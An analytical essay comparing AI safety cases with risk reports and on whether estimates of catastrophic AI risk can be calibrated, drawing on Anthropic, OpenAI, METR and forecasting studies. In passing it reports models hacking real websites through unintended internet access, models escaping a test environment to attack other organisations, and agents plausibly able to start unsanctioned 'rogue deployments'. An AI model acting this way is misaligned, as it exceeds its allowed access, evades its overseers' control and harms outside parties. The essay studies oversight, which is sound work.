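Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries where failures can kill people used safety cases before AI developers did. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A developer's objective might be a yearly risk of catastrophe below 1%, and the scope might exclude customers who can retrain the model. Buhl and colleagues think spelling out the argument helps developers and outsiders find its weak steps.

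Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a model's yearly risk is 0.1% but sees a 5% chance that it is 8%. The best estimate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.495%

or about 0.5%. In a risk report, the assessor can write exactly that. Whether a safety case succeeds depends on the standard. If the best estimate has to be below 1%, the developer passes. If the developer has to be 99% sure that the risk is below 1%, it fails, because it is only 95% sure.

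A safety case can therefore require a lot of caution without using conservative estimates. But the developer writing it wants it to pass, so a strict standard gives them a reason to report low risk estimates.

### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, builds on this worry in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will distort their thinking. He considers it very likely that the company would proceed regardless, which would make the distortion worse because the safety case would then mainly serve to make the company look good. He accepts that companies will also want to play down the dangers in a risk report, but a risk report is at least supposed to present the strongest arguments on both sides.

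Greenblatt's ideal risk report would cover security failures, cases of models misbehaving, commitments the company didn't keep, and dangers it can't rule out. It would also include interviews with staff about current and future risks. Experts with no stake in the company would comment on the level of risk and on anything the company had removed. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company would write the report, though Greenblatt thinks staff might share less bad news with each other if they expected an outsider to publish it.

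He also raises an objection to his own proposal, which is that developers should have to show that it is safe to go ahead, and a risk report lets them go ahead without a good reason. Evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. A developer without enough evidence can't make a safety case, which sounds like a reason to pause, but in a risk report it can say that there is no compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like a reason to continue.

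Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he expects that insisting on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that "their safety case is poor" wouldn't alarm people enough to make them act. He also thinks this requirement would make a developer's staff less likely to look for evidence of danger. He thinks developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They might also include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

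He assumes in his reply that nobody can stop a developer whose safety case fails. A commenter on the essay pointed out that safety cases would work differently if someone evaluated them and could restrict a company's research. Nuclear regulators have that power over reactors, and no company would risk submitting a careless case to them. Greenblatt's prediction seems reasonable where no such regulator exists.

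Missing evidence needn't reassure the reader of a risk report either. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%. A test gives a reassuring result for 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, and the company publishes only reassuring results. If the reader knows the company ran the test but sees no result, the chance of danger rises to 30%. If the reader thinks there was only an even chance that the company ran it, the chance of danger rises to about 8%. A calibrated reader should therefore treat missing results as evidence of danger when the company had a reason to withhold them. But many readers won't do this, and the objection Greenblatt describes is mainly about them.

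### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has described from inside Anthropic how a strict standard affects the people who apply it. Under Anthropic's old safety policy, a model that reached either of two high capability thresholds would have needed far stronger safeguards, including protection from state-backed hackers. One threshold concerned chemical and biological weapons, and the other concerned AI that could take over AI research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic.

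Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

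This is valuable testimony, because few people who assess risk for a company say publicly that they felt pushed towards reassuring answers. Karnofsky also had a reason to stress the pressure, since he had spent about a year arguing for a new policy. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, because calls can be reasonable individually but biased as a group. If an assessor made ten close calls that could fairly go either way, and decided them all in the reassuring direction, each decision would be reasonable, but the chance of getting that result by tossing a coin is 1 in 1,024.

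The same policy had a different effect when the company could bear its consequences. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. Two cases from one company are thin evidence, but they suggest that automatic consequences distort an assessment when they are large. A developer might be fairly honest in a safety case that leads to a moderate precaution, but probably not in one that could shut down its main business.

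### The policy that introduced Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" of its own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in a Risk Report, which is "simply supposed to characterize the current level of risk, whatever it is".

Anthropic publicly attributed the change to competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

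Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each main danger, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge significant risks even if other developers' models would pose them anyway. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and describe any noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report.

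Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, need to approve the report only if a major part of the case is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version.

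In general, no level of reported risk automatically stops Anthropic. But if the company is about to develop a model above that research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the policy would have it delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call on developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic still thinks developers should bear the burden of proof, but it won't commit to bearing it unless other developers do too.

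Some critics saw this as a broken promise. One of them, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The commenter accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but said that people who predicted such a revision had been dismissed and insulted. Karnofsky agreed that the policy had been easy to read as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he argued that rigid commitments can force a company into actions that don't reduce risk, and that people should judge the changes on their merits.

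The commenter also raised calibration, pointing out that Anthropic employees had said the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers. The commenter, an amateur in computer security, had repeatedly called this unachievable. Karnofsky wrote that he too had thought it unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, but had considered it a good goal to start with. A cautious standard that its own supporters don't expect to meet gives the public a false idea of what the company will do. If Anthropic had published an honest probability of keeping the commitment, outsiders would have known how much to rely on it.

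### How high is "low"?

Anthropic describes risk in words. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, it called the risk that misaligned models (ones that act on aims their developers wouldn't approve of) would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In a 2026 report on its more powerful Mythos Preview model, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic believed the risk had risen, but the rating "very low" was too broad to show the change.

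According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can't tell whether that means twice the risk or a hundred times. The two ratings are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic had corrected a summary that made the same one-step change by mistake, describing the alignment risk of two new models as "low" when the full text had "very low".

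The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's main argument step by step in his post *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misalignment after safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, this is the probability that it occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In the argument as Mowshowitz quotes it, however, Anthropic uses phrases instead of numbers. For example, it calls serious misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if such misalignment exists.

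Words are a poor substitute for numbers here because the parts of the formula depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one did. Suppose that first claim has a 90% chance of being true.

| | Chance of serious misalignment | Share of harm that gets past safeguards |
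|---|---|---|
| Claim true (90%) | 1% | 10% |
| Claim false (10%) | 20% | 90% |
| Average | 2.9% | 18% |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.5%. But the two figures are high together or low together, so the right calculation is

0.9 × 1% × 10% + 0.1 × 20% × 90% = 1.89%

or more than three times as much. An assessor who judges each step separately and concludes that they are all fairly low could easily make this mistake without noticing.

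Anthropic relies mostly on its own judgement for the individual steps and adds caution at the end. It concluded that the risk was "very low based on these claims" but rated it "low" for two different reasons, "an abundance of caution" and its increased uncertainty. If the company thought its argument might be wrong and the danger much greater, averaging over that possibility raises its best estimate, so "low" may be what it actually believes. If "very low" already allowed for that possibility, "low" is a conservative estimate. Mowshowitz favoured a rating of "low" even for someone who broadly accepted Anthropic's claims, because the whole model of the risk was so uncertain. On that view, "low" corrected the estimate, and Anthropic was wrong to present it as extra caution.

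Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

The August report shows an advantage of publishing regularly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its February verdict. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and that neither of the two worsened ratings rose above "low". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing mistakes it could have kept to itself. For instance, it had directly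 trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources. A company arguing that its models are safe would have less reason to disclose such mistakes.

Still, the worse ratings had few consequences for Anthropic. Its policy didn't require it to stop when a risk was rated "low", so the August report doesn't show whether the company would be equally frank about a risk it thought was high.

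### Why METR rejected the February argument

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

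METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have given that answer whether they believed the chance was 40% or 0.1%, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

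The survey's wording and follow-up also favoured a reassuring result. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and it put the main question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to counting that person as a "no".

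METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with only the worried people can bias the results even if everyone is polite. Suppose two of the five and two of the other eleven had misread the question. Talking only to the five would correct two answers that were too alarming but leave two that were too reassuring.

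METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued only that the model couldn't fully automate research. If AI did all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Nobody required Anthropic to show that the risk was below a standard, yet its February risk report had the weakness that Greenblatt expects of safety cases. The company started from a reassuring conclusion and collected evidence that could hardly have contradicted it.

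Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but allowed it to appear without removing anything. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never come out.

### METR's own wording

METR also assesses risk itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

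METR's summary gives no probability, and "plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. METR had criticised Anthropic for a survey answer that covered everything from 0% to 50%, but its own conclusion is at least as vague. METR did separate what the agents could do, what they might try and whether safeguards would stop them, so readers can see where the danger lies. The summary would have been more useful with even a rough probability, such as a 20% chance that an agent would attempt a rogue deployment in the next six months.

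METR disclosed several limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and companies could remove private information about themselves. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. An outside assessor is under less pressure than one inside the company, but these limits probably still make its report milder.

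### OpenAI's case for safety cases

OpenAI took the other side in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models become more complex in new ways with each advance.

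The best argument for safety cases is their timing. A model can do harm while its developer is still training it, and a report every three to six months may arrive too late. A safety case is part of the decision, so the developer has to explain why the next step is safe before taking it. Risk reports, however, can cover models the developer never releases and dangers that build up between decisions.

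OpenAI's guidelines also include several protections against one-sided arguments. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) explains that a member of another team has to write a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal overseers can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a new problem that might undermine the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

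With these additions, the safety case starts to resemble Greenblatt's proposal, in which reviewers attack the developer's argument and estimate the risk themselves. The dissent report matters most because its author doesn't have to reach a reassuring conclusion, although that person still works for OpenAI.

A week after OpenAI fired them, safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. The three said the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. They are describing their own dismissal, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, OpenAI will struggle to find people willing to write a harsh dissent report.

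OpenAI has since put part of the plan into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company introduced safety cases and paused training of its most capable models for about eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company can accept a pause of that length, so its assessors are under much less pressure than Karnofsky's colleagues, who had to consider one that might last for years.

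### Would a required margin help?

If companies understate risk, a regulator could demand a margin to make up for it. Suppose society wants a developer to pause whenever the yearly risk is above 3%. Suppose also that assessors under pressure understate the risk only if doing so would avoid a pause, and that they can't report less than a third of their real estimate without the evidence obviously contradicting them. The regulator could set the limit at 3%, or add a threefold margin and set it at 1%.

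| What the assessor believes | Reported under a 3% limit | Result | Reported under a 1% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | Continue | 0.5% | Continue |
| 2% | 2% | Continue | 1% | Continue |
| 6% | 3% | Continue | 6% | Pause |
| 12% | 12% | Pause | 12% | Pause |

One important benefit of the margin is that it stops the developer with a 6% risk. A risk as high as 9% could get through under the 3% limit, but lowering the limit to 1% blocks anything above 3%. A required margin can therefore protect the public from self-serving estimates, as long as there is a limit to how far assessors can understate the risk.

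The margin doesn't make the estimates honest, though. The developer with a 2% risk used to report it accurately and now reports 1%. A scrupulous developer with the same risk would report 2% and have to pause, although its risk is below the level society wanted to prevent. The margin thus penalises the developers who don't need it and gives them a reason to start shading their figures too.

A stricter limit also makes a pause more likely, which gives the company more reason to look for other ways around the limit. For example, it can redefine the danger. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's August report narrowed the definition of its threshold for new biological weapons to cover only models that could replace scarce human experts. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering it alone. A company can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic did this openly in February,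 and gave its reasons, after finding that its old commitments would have required a pause it didn't think wise.

Pressure to release models quickly can weaken safety without changing the risk estimate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees had already reported the danger, so adding a safety margin to a risk estimate wouldn't have fixed the security.

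Making the evidence harder to distort would do more good than a larger margin. If outside reviewers could stop assessors from understating a risk by more than a factor of 1.5, no risk above 4.5% would pass a 3% limit, and the developer who honestly reported 2% could still proceed.

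## Can anyone check that an AI risk estimate is calibrated?

Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to hide evidence, but an honest assessor who has all the evidence can still be badly wrong. Unlike a weather forecaster, that assessor can't check their estimates by counting outcomes, because there haven't been any AI catastrophes.

### How many quiet assessments would it take?

Suppose assessors give each of many models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a critic thinks the real risk is 3%. If the assessors are right, each model has a 99% chance of causing no catastrophe. If the critic is right, the chance is 97%. Each quiet result therefore favours the assessors by a factor of 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, and after n independent quiet results the factor is

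(0.99 / 0.97)^n

For the evidence to favour the assessors by 20 to 1, this has to reach 20, so

n = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.97) = 2.996 / 0.0204 ≈ 147

A company that published an assessment every three months would need almost 37 years to produce that many.

All 147 results also have to be quiet. Even if the risk is 1%, the chance of that is 0.99^147, or 23%. The assessors would probably see a catastrophe before they could prove their estimate right. The catastrophe wouldn't settle the argument, since it would favour the critic by only 3 to 1, and another 54 quiet results would cancel it. Smaller risks take even longer to check. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 1,500 quiet assessments.

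This calculation is generous because it treats the assessments as independent. Several companies may rely on the same kind of test, and the same few groups may be looking for a model to misuse. If the 147 models came in batches of ten, with the models in each batch either all safe or all dangerous, they would count as only about 15 results and would favour the assessors by about 1.4 to 1. The models also differ in what they can do, so a hundred uneventful results from models that couldn't plan an attack are weak evidence about one that can.

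Precautions make the record even harder to interpret. Suppose an assessor reports a 3% risk, the company adds safeguards that cut it to 1%, and nothing happens. That outcome gives almost no evidence about whether 3% was right. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) contrasts AI with asteroids, where scientists can estimate the risk if nobody does anything. AI has no clear equivalent of nobody doing anything, because companies make their models controllable in order to sell them. An assessor can still name the safeguards and write "3% with the present ones, 1% with the new ones", so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But events can test only one of those two figures.

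### Extreme events are harder even with good data

Wind forecasters have the long records that AI assessors lack, and they still have trouble with extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of statistical model, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks, on British wind speeds. It checks the models for "tail calibration", which means that winds above a chosen speed occur as often as the forecasts imply and that, when they do occur, the forecasts of their strength are also calibrated.

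All three kinds of model failed, including the more flexible ones. When the researchers changed the training to penalise errors about extreme winds, forecasts of those winds improved but forecasts of ordinary winds got worse. A perfect model wouldn't face this trade-off, but an imperfect one has to be wrong somewhere, and normal training mostly fits it to common weather. So a forecaster's good record on everyday questions doesn't show that their estimates of disasters are reliable.

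The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, while another knows it too but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

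The example requires so many forecasts partly because the two forecasters work on different sets of events and would treat most events identically. If both forecast the same events, and someone compared their Brier scores only on those where the second wrote 1% in place of a lower true figure, about 800 forecasts would be enough. A forecaster who wrote 1% for one-in-a-million events would be easier to catch. Three hundred such forecasts with no event would look suspicious, because true 1% risks would produce at least one event 95% of the time.

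Forecasting organisations could collect that many forecasts about rare but ordinary events and learn who exaggerates small risks in general. That would not show whether the same people exaggerate the risk from AI, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument. An excellent record of forecasting elections gives us no special reason to trust a forecaster who predicts that aliens will land next year.

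### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

One substitute for a record of catastrophes is to test the same forecasters on questions that will be answered soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on dangers to humanity with 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant subject and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

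Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On four questions about its progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Because all four questions depended on the pace of AI improvement, the four results provide little more evidence than one would. The forecasters also overestimated how fast climate technology would advance.

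The institute had hoped to learn whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100.

Nearer events were more useful in a study of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000.

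| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against misuse of AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

It would take almost 250 years without an epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1. The survey participants' assumption about when AI would match top virologists could be checked much sooner. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecast was at least five years out, and by their own figures, correcting it raises the estimated risk fivefold.

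*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which forecasters erred in the other direction. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial came out, 77 forecasters predicted what share of novices would complete its three core tasks. The median forecast for novices with AI was 27%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, predicted 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

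When the forecasters in the second survey learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 barely changed, falling from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their starting estimate of 0.3% is also odd, because o3 had already met the condition that the earlier experts thought would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. Perhaps the second group thought that solving problems on paper mattered less. But it raises doubt about whether people follow their own conditional forecasts when the condition comes true.

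Another way to check is to look at small disasters. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford suggests that we might learn something about large losses of money or life from smaller ones, which we can observe. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and physics links them to large ones. Nobody knows how small AI accidents relate to large ones. Suppose an AI accident that kills 1,000 people happens once a decade. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident three times rarer, one that kills a billion would happen about once in 7,300 years. If each increase makes it ten times rarer, one that kills a billion would happen once in ten million years. A good record of small accidents would improve the once-a-decade figure but leave the gap between those two estimates.

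### Breaking the risk into steps

Another approach is to divide a risk into parts that someone might be able to check. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in Paris, has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks this way. Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and method, and estimates a year's damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten criminal groups each attack 20 small firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $32 million a year.

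SaferAI also splits an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and gaining higher access rights. It first estimates every factor without AI, then asks experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. In its trial of the method, nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, an upper and a lower bound, and their confidence that the answer lay between the bounds. Superforecasters led a discussion of the experts' disagreements, and the experts answered again. A computer then drew a value for each factor, combined the values, and repeated this thousands of times. This gives a range for the final damage without multiplying one upper bound by another.

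The trial covered a single type of attack, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI has tested language models as a cheaper source of estimates for other types. It hasn't yet compared its results with real incidents, and it assumes that the factors are independent and that defences stay the same.

Those assumptions could matter more than any of the experts' numbers. If attacks become more profitable and ten more groups join in, the $32 million becomes $64 million. For this reason, one critic argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly, since they would allow for such effects without being told to. SaferAI replied that experts asked a broad question tend to imagine different situations, and that it would like to try both methods. Trying both seems best. If the steps imply $32 million but the same experts expect $100 million, either the model leaves something out or the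 experts haven't thought it through.

A model can also be useful when nobody can verify its overall risk estimate. The first full study of reactor accident probabilities, published in the United States in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator later withdrew its support for parts of it. But the study found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that had been the main worry. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a seemingly minor failure.

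Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems: the structure of the models, their scope, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to validate the results, and governance. They compare estimates built from scenarios, like SaferAI's, with the use of Bayesian networks (maps of linked probabilities) to set thresholds. They think progress will also depend on independent evaluation, disclosure, and institutions that can keep the models up to date. Of the problems they list, validation bears most directly on calibration. Dividing a risk into steps only partly solves it, because companies can count attempted break-ins but nobody can count how often a model escapes its developer's control and can't be stopped.

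### Comparing independent groups

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which over a tenth of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) dies within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

The answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate for 2030 of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and for 2050 of 1% and 5%. A reader who thinks these panels, like the 2022 group, expect AI to improve too slowly can use the experts' own figures for rapid progress instead of inventing a multiplier.

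The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes an automated version that the institute launched on 11 September 2026. Four leading models, two from Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines and two from OpenAI, forecast the same kinds of disaster, and a public dashboard shows the median. At launch, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

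An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, which is a reason to take the dashboard seriously. But a benchmark has to use questions whose answers become known, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that accuracy on those questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophes. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so they aren't a fully independent check on the human experts. Their main advantage is that they can answer hundreds of questions about smaller harms without tiring, and we will eventually be able to check those forecasts against what happened.

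If two groups disagree widely enough, at least one must be wrong. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. The worried group's median moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

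The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap between them. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly the world can change and how far to trust long chains of theoretical argument, which no result due by 2030 would settle.

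Agreement among forecasters wouldn't be strong evidence of calibration either, because their estimates could converge without anyone learning more about AI. Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, so the institute has sometimes rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a tournament has published its median, people can do well in the next one by staying close to it.

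### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the alarm that followed partly to a difference in how people use such numbers. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

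Jake Gold (2026), a software engineer who called such statements irresponsible, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a probability from someone with Hubinger's job title implies both expertise and evidence, and that neither exists for an event nobody has seen. Valentine (2026) makes a milder version of the point in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. Most probabilities that people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from a tested method. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing, and later admitted to guessing, you would feel misled even if the guess was sincere.

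Gold wants people to give the warning without the number. But listeners then have to guess whether "a serious risk" means 0.3% or 30%. Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her 15% estimate of the chance of doom as optimistic. But because she gave a number, the misunderstanding was at least visible. The best of the alternatives Valentine lists is to say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that the speaker's own figure would be 20%. Valentine admits that people who quote such statements usually leave out the caveats.

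AI risk estimates also describe different events. In June, the University of Queensland (2026) reported that a panel of experts had judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts. That doesn't contradict the 0.3%, because the definitions differ.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | 5 years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
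| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| Automated forecasts | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | 0.47% / 6% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Over 10% |

A single expensive cyberattack could satisfy the first definition, so the Queensland figures are compatible with the institute's, but Hubinger's is not. His figure should be lower than the experts' 2%, because killing everyone is a narrower event than killing a tenth of humanity and ten years is shorter than the period to 2050, but it is at least five times higher. Careless retelling adds to the confusion. In its launch post, the institute says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of human extinction, but Axios, to which he gave the figure, reported that he was talking about things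 going "really, really badly".

Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore all these numbers when making policy. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a reliable theory and the forecaster's record. They find none of these available for extinction by AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't such a reason. This is a strong objection to using a number in place of an argument, but they don't object to people making or publishing forecasts.

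They are less convincing when they suggest that the estimates are probably inflated. They argue, plausibly, that people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. But they also say that the logarithmic score gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of their range, because the penalty is unlimited if the forecaster calls something impossible and it then happens. They concede in a footnote that the forecaster does best to report the average, which is just the best estimate. They also set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that only people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

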